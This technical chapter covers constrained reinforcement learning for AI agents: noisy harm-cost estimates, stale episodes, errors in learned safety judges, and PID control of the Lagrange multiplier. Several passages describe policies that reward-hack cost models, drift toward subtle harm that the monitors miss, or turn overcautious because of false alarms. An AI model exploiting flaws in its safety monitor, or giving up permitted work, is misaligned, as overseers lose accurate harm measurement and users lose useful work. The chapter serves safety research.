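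Long episodes also differ from short ones in their outcomes. *AsyncWebRL* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to use websites and found that failed episodes averaged 12.5 steps, while successful ones averaged 5.1. If every step carried a 1% risk of harm, 5% of the short episodes and 12% of the long ones would be harmful. With equal numbers of each, the true rate would be 8.4%. A trainer that computed the rate only from the episodes that finished first would get 5% and leave λ unchanged.

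*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes this selection effect at the start of training, when short episodes fill the first batches. It avoids the effect by collecting several batches' worth of episodes before the first update, sorting them by length and drawing from every part of the range. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) uses the 64 completed episodes that started earliest for each update. The imbalance may fade on its own later in a run, because slow episodes eventually finish. In two runs of *Frontis-MA1* (2026), which trained agents on machine-learning engineering, each task's count stayed within two steps of the median.

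Filtering can bring the imbalance back. Many trainers discard episodes that are too old, which are disproportionately the long ones. Some also leave out groups in which every attempt succeeded or every attempt failed, because they offer no reward differences to learn from. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) do both when training a coding agent. This is sensible for the policy step, but a harm rate computed from the remaining episodes covers only tasks of middling difficulty. A trainer can avoid the problem by computing Ĵ_C from every completed episode before filtering.

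### Old policies

A synchronous trainer waits for every episode to finish before it updates, while an asynchronous trainer keeps collecting episodes during the update. Over 40 matched steps in *Frontis-MA1*, asynchronous training cut the average step from 97.0 minutes to 50.8. According to *Seer* (2025), many practitioners still prefer synchronous training because it converges best and keeps rewards stable.

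In asynchronous training, the episodes come from older versions of the policy. In the mildest form, which *INTELLECT-3* (2025) calls one-step off-policy training, each batch comes from the policy before the latest update. Agents often fall further behind, and one long episode can contain text from several versions. Recent measurements of the lag, in updates, include these:

- The web agents of Bai and colleagues had an average lag of about 1.5, under a cap of 2.
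- The coding agent in *Arctic-SWE* had an average lag of 3.1, with a tenth of cases above 4.7. Liu and colleagues traced much of this to one overloaded server, which was handling 186 requests while others had 8. Better load balancing reduced the average to 2.0 and the number of episodes discarded for age from 27 per update to 0.8.
- The software-engineering setup in *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) trained on 128 episodes per update and allowed up to 1,024 in progress. If all those slots are in use, an episode takes about eight updates to finish.

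In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) divide the lag into what builds up while an episode runs and what builds up while it waits for the trainer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and varied the maximum lag. Larger maximums slowed early learning, most clearly when the maximum was eight updates. The experiment had no constraint, so this result shows only how lag affects the policy step.

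Old episodes cause a separate problem for the multiplier. A trainer can partly correct the policy step by weighting each token by its probability ratio ρ, as in PPO. Correcting an episode's cost the same way would require multiplying the ratios of all its tokens. Ratios above 2 are rare in *Arctic-SWE*, about one token in 100,000, but Liu and colleagues found some above 500, and the product over a whole episode could take almost any value, so in practice the trainer would use old costs uncorrected.

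In the two-variable model, swings grow about 1.8-fold over 120 updates when the cost reading is one update old, 3.2-fold when it is two updates old, and 5.5-fold when it is three updates old, which is about the coding agent's lag before load balancing. These figures are for swings that start small. Once λ reaches zero, the floor restarts the cycle and stops further growth.

Friction can offset some delay. The swings shrink as long as c exceeds roughly ηb times the delay in updates. With c = 0.05 and a delay of three updates, the swing in each cycle is still about half as large as in the last, compared with a fifth without the delay. Because this rule multiplies the delay by the dual step, a delay that is harmless with a small step can destabilise the loop with a large one.

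The trainer can avoid some of the delay by scoring each episode when it finishes instead of when the policy step uses it. The multiplier update then gets the episode's cost without waiting for the policy step. That wait can be long, because completed episodes pile up whenever collection outpaces training.

A more radical option is to update the multiplier within an episode. Jeong, Ko and Hong (2026), in *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?*, compared the two approaches in simulated wireless networks with limits on energy use and on how often users switch base stations. One method updated its multipliers after each episode. The other raised a multiplier at every time step in which use exceeded the allowance, and came close to its final performance after a single training episode. Under tight limits, however, its multipliers built up too late unless the designers rescaled them. Updating within an episode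 could work for an agent's spending, which is visible at every purchase, but not for harm that the trainer discovers only by reading the finished episode.

### What each remedy costs

The table compares several ways to steady the multiplier. Unless otherwise noted, the true rate is 10%, the intra-task correlation is 0.5 and η = 0.1. The drift is over 100 updates, with a policy that does not respond to the multiplier. In most rows, the drift equals the error of one reading because 0.1 × √100 = 1.

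| Change | Error of one reading | Drift of λ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (8 tasks × 8 episodes) | 0.080 | 0.080 | None |
| 8 tasks × 16 episodes | 0.077 | 0.077 | Twice the episodes |
| 16 tasks × 8 episodes | 0.056 | 0.056 | Twice the episodes |
| λ updated from 64 separate evaluation episodes, one per task | 0.038 | 0.038 | Twice the episodes, and a wait or a delay |
| Moving average, 90% weight on the past | 0.018 | 0.074 | Readings nine updates old on average |
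| η = 0.05 | 0.080 | 0.040 | Twice the total excess before λ reaches λ* |

A moving average of the measured costs does little to steady λ. It reduces the error of a single reading by more than three quarters without requiring more episodes, but λ is already a running sum, so averaging the readings first hardly changes their total. It only spreads each error over several updates. The average also adds lag, which makes the swings in the two-variable model grow about 14-fold over 120 updates when there is no friction. With c = 0.05, they grow by about 20% per cycle, whereas without the average they would shrink to a fifth. *λ-Controlled GRPO* (2026) includes a comparison method with a multiplier driven by such an average, but its main method replaces the multiplier with a direct rule. A short average over two or three batches amplifies the swings less, but it also removes less of the jitter.

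Larger batches reduce the drift only if the extra episodes come from new tasks. If the total is fixed at 6,400 episodes, for example, a developer might choose between 100 updates of 64 episodes and 50 updates of 128. Doubling the batch halves both the drift, to 0.04, and the distance a given excess can move λ over the run. Halving η has the same two effects but keeps all 100 policy updates. A developer who wants only a steadier multiplier should therefore reduce η first. Larger batches may still be worthwhile for the policy's own gradient, or where spare processors can collect the extra episodes in parallel.

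The same reasoning applies when the multiplier is updated after every episode. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this while the agent is in use and its weights are fixed. A single yes-or-no cost is extremely noisy, but 64 such updates with a step of η/64 add up to one update with a step of η on the average cost of the 64 episodes. The noise is therefore no worse, as long as the developer reduces the step in this way.

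A smaller dual step requires no extra episodes and makes the loop more tolerant of delay, but it leads to the slow correction described in the previous section. In *LACONIC*, Liu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with small enough steps, the multiplier's error shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηξ per update, where ξ is a lower bound on how strongly the cost responds to λ. Halving the error takes 14 updates if ηξ is 0.05, and 69 if it is 0.01, which is most of a typical agent run. The proof assumes exact costs and a policy that responds fully to each new λ, so a real run would probably be slower.

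Separate evaluation episodes allow one attempt per task, which halves the error of an 8 × 8 batch. Running them on the newest policy also removes the delay, but only if training waits for the results. Each wait could be long. In *Frontis-MA1*, synchronous steps took 46 minutes longer than asynchronous ones, which would add up to more than three days over 100 updates. If training continues in the meantime, the cost measurement is at least one update old when it arrives. Each evaluation should also use new tasks. With a fixed set of 64, the curve looks steadier, but the error from the choice of tasks never averages out, and λ settles at the value that is right for those 64 tasks.

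Evaluation episodes are more useful at the end, when the developer has to choose which saved policy to deploy. Estimating a harm rate near 5% to within one percentage point (one standard error) takes about 475 episodes on different tasks, roughly as many as seven updates use. The training batches cannot replace them. If ten saved policies all have a true harm rate of 5%, and the developer tests each on 64 independent episodes, there is an 83% chance that at least one policy will show zero or one harmful episodes, a rate below 2%. Success rates on agent benchmarks also vary by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that estimates from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The developer should therefore pick a policy on one set of episodes and measure its harm rate on another.

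## Errors of learned cost models and safety judges

Sampling error shrinks as the trainer collects more episodes, but systematic error, which is built into the cost model, does not. If the model flags every email that mentions a password, it does so in a batch of 6,400 episodes just as in a batch of 64, and the multiplier update counts every flag as harm. Systematic errors change the rate of harm at which training settles.

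### The measured rate and the true one

Let p be the true share of harmful episodes. The cost model's sensitivity s is the share of harmful episodes that it flags, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless episodes that it flags. The measured rate q adds up both kinds of flag:

q = sp + f(1 − p)

Dual ascent holds q at the limit d, because q is all it receives. Setting q = d and solving for p gives the true rate at which training settles, as long as the limit restrains the agent at all:

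p = (d − f)/(s − f)

The table applies this to the office agent and its 5% limit.

| Sensitivity s | False-alarm rate f | True rate when the measured rate is 5% | Share of flagged episodes that are harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 2.6% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 4.3% | 57% |
| 0.8 | 0.06 | Limit out of reach | – |

In the first row, the agent does about half as much harm as the developer allowed, and its task success falls as a result. In the second, it does twice as much harm as allowed. In the third, harm is close to the allowed level only because two errors nearly cancel. More than half of the flagged episodes are harmless, so a large part of the policy step discourages harmless behaviour.

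In the last row, an agent that never did any harm would still have a measured rate of 6%. No policy can satisfy the limit, so λ rises indefinitely, by at least 0.005 per update with Han's step size of 0.5. Capping λ would stop the rise, but the limit would still be impossible to satisfy. In a real run, f would change, because a rising λ also rewards the agent for avoiding whatever sets off false alarms. For example, if emails set off false alarms, the agent may stop writing them.

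A developer who knows s and f can correct for them by moving the limit. For a true rate of 5% with s = 0.8 and f = 0.03, the measured limit should be 0.8 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%, or 6.85%. At low limits, f matters much more than s. If the measured limit is left at 5%, the true rate settles at 2.6%. Raising f from 0.03 to 0.04 lowers that to 1.3%, whereas reducing s from 0.8 to 0.76 only changes it to 2.7%. f is also easier to estimate, since harmless episodes are plentiful. Estimating it to within one percentage point (one standard error) takes about 290 harmless episodes, checked by people. Finding 100 harmful episodes to estimate s would mean checking about 2,000 episodes at a 5% harm rate.

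### False alarms over long episodes

Many cost models score one step at a time, and an episode then counts as harmful if any of its steps is flagged. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per step, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is

1 − 0.999^50 = 4.9%

If a cost model wrongly flags one safe step in 1,000 and its errors are independent, it flags about 4.9% of safe 50-step episodes, which is nearly all of a 5% limit on flagged episodes. If it also detects 80% of unsafe episodes, training would settle at a true violation rate of about 0.16%. With 52-step episodes, false alarms alone would exceed the limit, so even a perfectly safe policy could not meet it. To keep the false-alarm rate of a 50-step episode at 3%, the cost model can wrongly flag only about one step in 1,600.

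The calculation assumes that false alarms at different steps are independent. If one harmless file name sets off the alarm every time it appears, the alarms cluster in fewer episodes and the total is lower. Either way, each additional step carries a small expected penalty, which gives the agent an incentive to finish early even when continuing would be harmless. Scoring the whole episode once avoids the compounding, but the cost model must then detect one bad action among tens of thousands of tokens, which probably lowers s.

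### How Safe RLHF builds and uses its cost model

Safe RLHF first appeared in 2023 and combined constrained training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns from people's judgements of its answers. Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers label an answer safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation or financial crime. The workers also ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt by harmfulness, separately from helpfulness.

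The cost model is a language model with 7 billion parameters whose last layer outputs a single number C. For a pair in which answer a is more harmful than answer b, training minimises

−log σ(C_a − C_b) − log σ(h_a C_a) − log σ(h_b C_b)

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a number into a probability, and h is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's. The remaining terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it, which makes zero the boundary between them. Dai and colleagues explain this boundary by imagining a borderline answer with a cost of zero, so that each label becomes a comparison between the labelled answer and the borderline one.

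Rankings alone would not give the multiplier a usable limit. When Dai and colleagues trained a cost model on the rankings without the labels, its scores matched only 55.4% of the safety labels, and no cut-off separated safe answers from unsafe ones. With training on both rankings and labels, the first round's cost model classified 95.6% of test answers correctly. Accuracy was 84.5% in the second round and 85.9% in the third, when the data included adversarial prompts and answers from policies that had already been through safety training. Those answers were probably harder to judge.

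During training, the software keeps a moving average of the scores and updates the multiplier by

ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(Ĵ_C − d)

with a cost limit d of 0 in the first round and −3 in the later ones. The logarithm keeps λ above zero. It also makes the same excess move λ about 16 times as far at λ = 4 as at λ = 1, so λ reacts strongly when it is high and slowly when it is low.

A limit on the average score lets low scores offset high ones, as a limit on average tool calls does. So the developer can't tell from d what share of answers is allowed to be harmful, and the false-alarm formula, which is for yes-or-no flags, applies only loosely.

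Dai and colleagues published curves of λ and the average cost for the first round, which lasted about 300 steps. They say training uses a smaller λ once the model satisfies the constraint, which avoids pushing harmlessness too far. The cost curve comes from the same cost model used to update λ, so it can't reveal that model's mistakes. Human judgements of the final answers can reveal them, and these were favourable. The share of harmful answers on the evaluation prompts fell from 53.08% for the starting model to 2.45% after three rounds, and people also rated the answers as more helpful. None of seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

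Dai and colleagues obtained these results by collecting new judgements and training a new cost model for each round, at a total annotation cost of about $70,000. They warn that continued training against the same models easily leads to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits scoring errors. They therefore compared saved policies within each round, using a small human evaluation and a separate scoring model, and chose one that was well trained but not yet over-optimised. The experiments covered only single answers, and they list multi-turn conversations as future work.

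### Objections to the cost model

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that this cost model flags far too many safe answers. Their first objection is that when people rank two harmless answers, they must still mark one as more harmful, and training then raises its score. Five answers yield ten comparisons but only five labels, so they argue that the rankings can outweigh the labels.

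Their example has a very safe answer with a score fixed at −0.9 and a second answer, also labelled safe, that people consistently rank as more harmful. With N comparisons and K labels, the best score C for the second answer satisfies

σ(C) = (N/K)(1 − σ(C + 0.9))

With five answers, N/K = 2 and C is about 0.1, so the cost model would classify a safe answer as unsafe.

The result depends on how one counts the labels. Dai and colleagues' loss includes a label term for both answers in every comparison, so an answer in ten comparisons has its label counted ten times. With N/K = 1, the equation gives C = −0.45, halfway between zero and the safer answer's score. C is halfway for any negative score of the safer answer, so in this example the rankings can raise a safe answer's score towards zero but never above it. This could still affect the multiplier, because it raises the average score without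 any change in harm.

There is more direct evidence for the second objection, that alarming words raise the score regardless of meaning. In one case, a user asked how to get sensitive information out of government databases, and the response was a refusal that described social engineering (tricking people into giving access) as dangerous and unethical. Human reviewers labelled the refusal safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model scored it as unsafe.

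Pandit and colleagues also used XSTest, a benchmark with 250 harmless prompts that sound alarming and 200 harmful ones. Human reviewers judged that a Safe RLHF policy had answered 221 of the harmless prompts appropriately. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 18 of the 250 answers to harmless prompts, while a replacement trained only on safe and unsafe labels accepted 225. An office agent that handles security notices or legal complaints would encounter similarly alarming words every day.

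The most extreme figures come from 1,000 examples in Safe RLHF's own test data. Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model flagged all 534 unsafe answers but also 422 of the 466 safe ones, a false-alarm rate of 91%. Its accuracy was therefore 57.8%, far below the 84.5% to 95.6% that Dai and colleagues report. The two teams may have used different model versions, samples or cut-offs. The 91% rate is also hard to reconcile with the success of Safe RLHF's training, because a cost model that scored nearly everything as harmful could hardly have produced an average cost of −3.

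The replacement model did much better on the same examples, with s = 0.985 and f = 0.047. But if those error rates carried over to the office agent, a 5% limit would hold its true rate of harm at 0.3%. A cost model can score very well on a test set that is half harmful and still flag harmless episodes too often for a limit this low.

Pandit and colleagues also tested whether a better cost model leads to a better policy. Their full method replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty, but one comparison kept Safe RLHF's multiplier and changed only the cost model. On 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, which try to trick a model into harmful answers, human evaluators judged 57.0% of answers safe with the old cost model and 71.0% with the new one. The share that was both safe and helpful rose from 47.0% to 64.5%. The new cost model was trained partly on examples of such tricks, so some of the gain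 may come from training data that resembled the test.

### Drift

A cost model's error rates are measured on a particular set of episodes, and they may stop applying as training changes the episodes. Suppose the office agent does open harm, such as deleting a shared folder, and subtle harm, such as revealing a salary through a hint in a meeting invitation. The cost model catches 90% of the open harm and 10% of the subtle harm. At λ = 0.8, the average penalty is 0.72 for an open harm and 0.08 for a subtle one, so training removes open harm first.

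As open harm disappears, the measured cost falls below the limit and λ falls. Subtle harm can then increase until the measured rate returns to 5%. If nine tenths of harm is open at the start, s is 0.82 and a measured 5% means a true rate of 6.1%. If nine tenths is subtle at the end, s is 0.18 and the true rate is 28% at the same measured rate. Neither curve shows this increase. It can happen without any intent to deceive, because the policy step favours successful episodes with low scores.

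A correction based on the original s and f would go out of date in the same way. Fresh human checks during training can reveal the change, but they have to include episodes the cost model passed. Checking only flagged episodes reveals false alarms but not missed harm.

### Yes-or-no scores and probabilities

Some judges return a probability that an answer is harmful, and the trainer can use it directly or round it to yes or no. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon et al., November 2026) compared the two in single-turn chat without a multiplier, so its results bear on how a policy drifts under each kind of score but not on how λ behaves.

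Lee and colleagues trained two chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with GRPO for 300 steps, using a commercial judge called Jev. On harmful prompts, one version of the reward was 1 minus the probability of harm Jev assigned. The other was 1 if that probability was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. A second judge, Qwen3Guard, scored the answers without affecting training. They counted an answer as a "confident miss" when Qwen3Guard labeled it harmful but Jev passed it with at least 93% confidence.

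The table compares the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with two training seeds for each reward. The first two result columns are shares of all answers to harmful prompts.

| Reward | Harmful answers | Confident misses | Confident misses as a share of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first seed | 10.3% → 3.0% | 1.48% → 0.54% | 14% → 18% |
| Probability, second seed | 13.9% → 4.0% | 1.74% → 1.30% | 13% → 32% |
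| Yes-or-no, first seed | 17.1% → 16.5% | 2.41% → 3.93% | 14% → 24% |
| Yes-or-no, second seed | 19.5% → 12.4% | 2.00% → 3.74% | 10% → 30% |

With the yes-or-no reward, missed harm grew by a statistically significant amount in both runs. The success rate of attacks in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% before training to about 16.5% in both runs, so an ordinary safety benchmark would not have revealed the problem. With the probability reward, missed harm fell in all 11 runs across both chat models, and the decrease was statistically significant in seven.

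Rounding the probability of harm to a yes-or-no reward discards information that GRPO needs. An answer with a 45% probability of harm gets the same reward as one with 1%, so training does not favor the second. In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight answers received the same reward, which left nothing to learn from. When the probabilities were used as rewards, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups.

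However, using probabilities did not prevent drift. In most comparisons, confident misses became a larger share of the remaining harm because training removed harm faster when Jev could detect it. In the second probability run, Jev's sensitivity, measured against Qwen3Guard, was at most 87% early on and at most 68% later. Even if Jev had raised no false alarms and caught everything except the confident misses, a multiplier tied to a 5% limit would have let the true rate of harm rise from about 5.7% to 7.4%.

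These figures depend on Qwen3Guard, which also makes mistakes. Two annotators checked 60 late answers that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged, and judged only 13.3% of them harmful. The annotators often disagreed. The check also covered only probability runs, so nobody has confirmed by hand that missed harm rose with the yes-or-no reward. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference judges overstated the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold.

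A second judge may not catch what the first one misses. On a separate set of human-labelled answers, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones. Another safety classifier, Llama-Guard-3, missed 15 of the same 30. If the two classifiers' errors were independent, it would have missed about three. The human check during training found ten harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed, and two much stronger language models caught only one of them.

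Probabilities also help the multiplier if they are calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the episodes scored at 10% are harmful. Their average is then an unbiased estimate of the true rate that doesn't require knowing s or f, and it is less noisy than a count of yes-or-no verdicts. But small calibration errors matter when the limit is 5%. On the human-labelled answers, the average calibration error was 1.4 percentage points for Jev, more than a quarter of that limit, and 5.6 points for the open classifier WildGuard. If a judge gives every harmless episode a 6% probability of harm, the policy cannot meet the limit, just as with a false-alarm rate of 6%.

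### Costs estimated in a learned world model

The studies by Dai et al., Pandit et al. and Lee et al. all concern single answers. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a multiplier and episodes of hundreds of steps, but its policy controls a robot arm, and the paper shows no curve of the multiplier. None of the four combines a learned cost model, long tool-use episodes and published multiplier curves.

The robot has to move objects without touching an obstacle. To avoid real collisions during training, the policy practises in a world model, a network that predicts the video frames the robot's actions would produce. A second, small network estimates the probability of contact at each step. The cost of an episode is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities. Ordinary dual ascent compares the average cost of 16 imagined episodes with a limit of 0.2.

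The robot's behaviour therefore affects λ through two learned models. The world model predicts eight steps at a time and builds each prediction on its earlier ones, so its errors can accumulate over an episode. The contact network then evaluates predicted scenes that may never have occurred in that form.

On one task, placing a bowl on a plate, the final policy had an average predicted cost of 0.101, about half the limit, but it touched the obstacle in 28% of episodes in the simulator used for testing. The two numbers measure different things, and the paper says the predicted cost does not show that the limit holds in deployment. Part of the gap comes from how cost is defined. An episode with three steps of certain contact and no risk elsewhere has a cost of 3/16, or 0.19, so a robot could briefly touch the obstacle in every episode and stay within the limit.

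Prediction error may account for more of the gap. Episodes with contact had about 31 contact steps on average, and any episode with at least 16 should cost 1. Unless a few very long contacts dominate that average, the true cost was probably well above 0.101. But the multiplier λ was updated using the predicted cost. With the paper's step size of 0.05, a predicted cost of 0.101 lowers λ by 0.005 per update. At that rate, λ would fall from its starting value of 0.2 to zero in 40 updates, and the runs lasted 20 to 100 updates.

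Given one step with contact and one without, the contact network ranked them correctly 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. Such a ranking can steer the policy in the right direction, and the share of bowl-task episodes without contact rose from 42% before this training to 72% after it. But halving every predicted probability would halve the cost that the multiplier receives without changing the ranking. A developer who wants to hold a limit therefore has to check the level of the scores as well as their order.

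## PID control of the multiplier

No update rule can correct a cost model that mismeasures the level of harm, because the rule uses only the measured cost. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) therefore adds a correction to its cost estimates before they enter the rule for λ. A better rule can still reduce the cycling that the feedback loop itself causes. Dual ascent responds only to the sum of past excesses. Stooke and colleagues added terms for the present excess and its recent change, which turns the update into proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, a widely used engineering method.

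### The algorithm

The developer chooses three non-negative constants, called gains: K_P, K_I and K_D. The running sum I and the stored previous cost both start at zero. After each batch, the trainer does the following:

1. Subtract the limit from the average cost to get the excess g.
2. Subtract the previous average cost from the new one to get the rise. If the cost fell, set the rise to zero.
3. Add g to I. If I is now negative, set it to zero.
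4. Set λ = max(0, K_P·g + K_I·I + K_D·rise).
5. Store the new average cost for the next update.

With K_P = K_D = 0, this is dual ascent with step size K_I. The important difference is that the trainer recomputes λ at each update, so the proportional and derivative terms can disappear as quickly as they appeared.

In the office agent example, the limit on harmful episodes is 5%, K_P = 1, K_I = 0.1, K_D = 1 and the running sum is 8. The previous batch had 3 harmful episodes out of 64 and the new one has 6. The excess over the limit is 0.044, the rise from the previous batch is 0.047 and the sum becomes 8.044, so λ = 0.044 + 0.804 + 0.047 = 0.895. If the next batch has 2 harmful episodes, the excess is −0.019, the rise counts as zero and λ drops to 0.784. Dual ascent would have lowered it by only 0.002. The quick drop would be useful if the agent had really improved, but batches of 64 differ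 by four harmful episodes fairly often by chance.

The stored cost starts at zero, so the derivative term counts the agent's entire initial cost as an increase on the first update. A developer can avoid this by storing the first measured cost before switching the term on.

### What each term contributes

The proportional term adds the friction that dual ascent lacks. In the spending model, each unit of λ lowers spending by b = 0.1 dollars per update, so a proportional term of K_P·g removes a fraction bK_P of the excess at every update. This affects spending exactly as the friction c does in the earlier model. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, the swing is multiplied by √0.9 at each update and halves in about 13 updates. At K_P = 1.9 the cycles disappear.

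With K_P = 1, spending peaks 28 cents over the limit at update 12, compared with 50 cents at update 16 under dual ascent. λ reaches 0.65 instead of 1. Spending returns to the limit at about update 36, dips 4 cents below it, and then settles.

The improvement is greater for a harm rate, which cannot go below zero. With the same numbers and a 5% limit, harm under dual ascent rose to 55% of episodes, and the agent then stayed overcautious until the end of the run. With K_P = 1, harm peaks at about 33%, falls to about 1% near update 47 and returns to 5%. Harm never reaches zero, so λ doesn't get stuck at a high value that small negative excesses reduce only slowly.

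The proportional term cannot replace the sum, because it is zero when spending is at the limit. With K_I = 0 and K_P = 1, spending would have to stay 50 cents over the limit to hold λ at 0.5. The sum therefore still has to reach λ*/K_I, which is $5 here, and the proportional term only reduces the overshoot. When spending first returns to the limit, the sum is about $5.80, compared with $10 under dual ascent.

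Stooke and colleagues derived the friction for a general problem. In their continuous version, a proportional term of strength β changes the equation of motion to

ẍ + (A + β∇g∇gᵀ)ẋ + αg∇g = 0

The new matrix ∇g∇gᵀ is the outer product of the cost's gradient with itself. It adds friction to weight movements that change the cost, and never reduces friction. Movements that leave the cost unchanged keep their existing friction, even if it is negative.

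The derivative term responds before the agent reaches its limit. When spending rises by 5 cents per update, a derivative gain of 5 slows the rise to 0.05/(1 + 0.1 × 5), or 3.3 cents. The term ignores falls in cost, so it doesn't lower λ just because the agent is improving. In the continuous analysis, a derivative term acts like added weight on the spring. It makes the system slower to speed up and weakens the existing friction. Stooke and colleagues warn that the derivative term may be prone to instability.

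### The Safety Gym experiments

Stooke and colleagues tested the method in 2020 on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks. A robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost when it touches hazards, which often lie in its path. Episodes last 1,000 steps. The main comparison used four tasks: one with a simple point robot and a cost limit of 25, one with a car and a limit of 50, and two with a four-legged, 12-jointed robot and limits of 50 and 200.

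On each task they varied K_I over several orders of magnitude with K_P set to 0, 0.25 or 1, and averaged four runs per setting. They judged each setting by final return (total reward per episode) and by the sum of all violations during training. A proportional term reduced the summed violations on every task for K_I below 0.1. On the harder goal task for the four-legged robot, adding this term gave combinations of high return and low violation that dual ascent did not reach at any K_I.

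A very large K_I also removed the cost oscillations. On the button-pressing task with a cost limit of 200, K_I = 0.1 alone and K_I = 0.001 with a proportional term both kept the cost fairly steady. But with the large K_I alone, λ jumped between extremes during the first 500 updates, and the long-run return was lower. With the smaller K_I and the proportional term, λ moved much less, so the robot could keep learning from reward at every update. A flat cost curve therefore doesn't show that the multiplier is well tuned, and a developer should plot λ as well.

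The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot on the same task. In two further tests, the experimenters raised the cost limit during training, from 10 to 35 for the point robot and from 50 to 100 for the car. The derivative term slowed the cost's rise to the new limit and reduced the overshoot.

These results were the best reported on the benchmark at the time, and the team tuned the gains by hand. The same gains would not suit an office agent, because an excess of 10 hazard contacts and an excess of 0.04 in a harm rate need very different gains to produce the same change in λ.

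### Reward scale

The gains also depend on the units of reward. If the office agent earned 10 points per finished task instead of 1, the best policy would stay the same but λ* would rise from 0.8 to 8. To get the same training run, the developer would have to multiply all three gains and any starting value of λ by 10.

Stooke and colleagues demonstrated this by multiplying the point robot's rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10 while leaving K_P at 0.1 and K_I at 0.001. The learning curves differed greatly. With rewards ten times as large, the controller behaved as if its gains were ten times too small, and λ had not reached its final value by the end of training.

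Their fix multiplies the cost part of the policy gradient by

‖∇J_R‖ / ‖∇J_C‖

the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of the cost gradient. At λ = 1, reward and cost then pull on the policy equally hard, whatever their units. With this correction the curves were nearly identical across the hundredfold range of reward scales. An alternative that compared how far each gradient would change the robot's behaviour also worked, though less uniformly.

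The correction would be harder to use on an agent with few harmful episodes. If a batch has none, a group comparison gives a cost gradient of zero and the ratio is undefined. If it has only two or three, much of the gradient's length is noise. The trainer also has to compute the two gradients separately, which takes extra computation and memory in a large model. If the task reward is always 0 or 1, it is simpler to choose the gains for that scale.

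### What noise does to each term

If a batch's average cost is typically off by σ, that error changes λ by K_I·σ through dual ascent and by K_P·σ through the proportional term. For a batch of eight tasks with eight attempts each, σ is 0.08, so with K_I = 0.1 and K_P = 1 the changes are 0.008 and 0.08.

The derivative term compares two readings, each with its own error, so the noise in the difference is about √2·σ. With the gain of 5 used above, the term would pass on up to 0.57, more than the correct price in the spending model. Because the term ignores falls in cost, its noise can only push λ up. Even when the true cost is constant, the term adds K_D·σ/√π to λ on average, here about 0.23. The running sum can settle lower to compensate, unless the agent needs no penalty. In that case the agent gives up task success in response to cost increases that are only noise.

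Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues examined the proportional term more closely in *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024). Without smoothing, the change in λ from one update to the next is

K_I·g + K_P·(g − previous g)

λ therefore starts to fall once the excess drops below K_P/(K_P + K_I) of its previous value, even while the agent is still over the limit. With K_P = 1 and K_I = 0.1, a drop of 9% is enough. When costs are exact, this is a useful brake. When they are noisy, chance alone produces such a drop in nearly half of the batches.

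Sohrabi and colleagues addressed this by smoothing the signal for the proportional term:

ξ ← νξ + (1 − ν)g

Here ν is the weight on the past. The running sum still uses the raw excess. The method was tested on a classifier required to give positive predictions at equal rates across demographic groups. With ν = 0, the multipliers were unstable, and larger values of K_P made them worse. With ν = 0.99, violations fell faster than under dual ascent and training accuracy was 92.4% rather than 89%, although both methods ended with a maximum violation of about 1.7%. The experiment updated the multipliers once per pass through the data, using the constraint's value on the whole training set, so the jitter must have come from the model's noisy training steps. An agent's costs would also have sampling error.

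Smoothing with ν = 0.99 gives the readings an average age of 99 updates, nearly the whole length of a typical agent run. Stooke and colleagues also smoothed, with ν = 0.95 for the proportional term and 0.9 for the derivative, which they measured over 15 updates. Each of their updates collected 13,312 steps, so about 13 episodes finished per update. But their comparison with the very large K_I ran for 40 million steps, or about 3,000 updates. Smoothing with ν = 0.95 gives an average age of 19 updates, which matters little over a run that long but would matter a great deal in an agent run of 120 updates.

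The table shows the effect in the spending model without friction, with K_I = 0.1. The second column is for exact costs. In the last two columns, the batch average is typically off by 8 cents, and the agent starts at its limit with the right λ.

| Proportional term | Updates for a swing to halve | Spending's typical distance from the limit after 120 updates | Typical error of λ |
|---|---|---|---|
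| None | Never | 6 cents | 0.06 |
| K_P = 0.25 | 55 | 4 cents | 0.04 |
| K_P = 1 | 13 | 3 cents | 0.09 |
| K_P = 1, ν = 0.5 | 12 | 3 cents | 0.06 |
| K_P = 1, ν = 0.95 | 86 | 5 cents | 0.06 |

The proportional term makes true spending steadier even though it makes λ jumpier, because most of the added jitter reverses at the next update, before the policy has changed much. Smoothing with ν = 0.5 removes a third of the jitter without weakening the damping, but ν = 0.95 removes nearly all of the term's benefit because spending has already changed again by the time the smoothed excess responds.

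The proportional term helps less if the policy already has some friction. With c = 0.05, dual ascent alone keeps spending within about 2.5 cents of the limit. Setting K_P = 1 reduces this only to 2.2 cents and triples the typical error of λ to 0.09.

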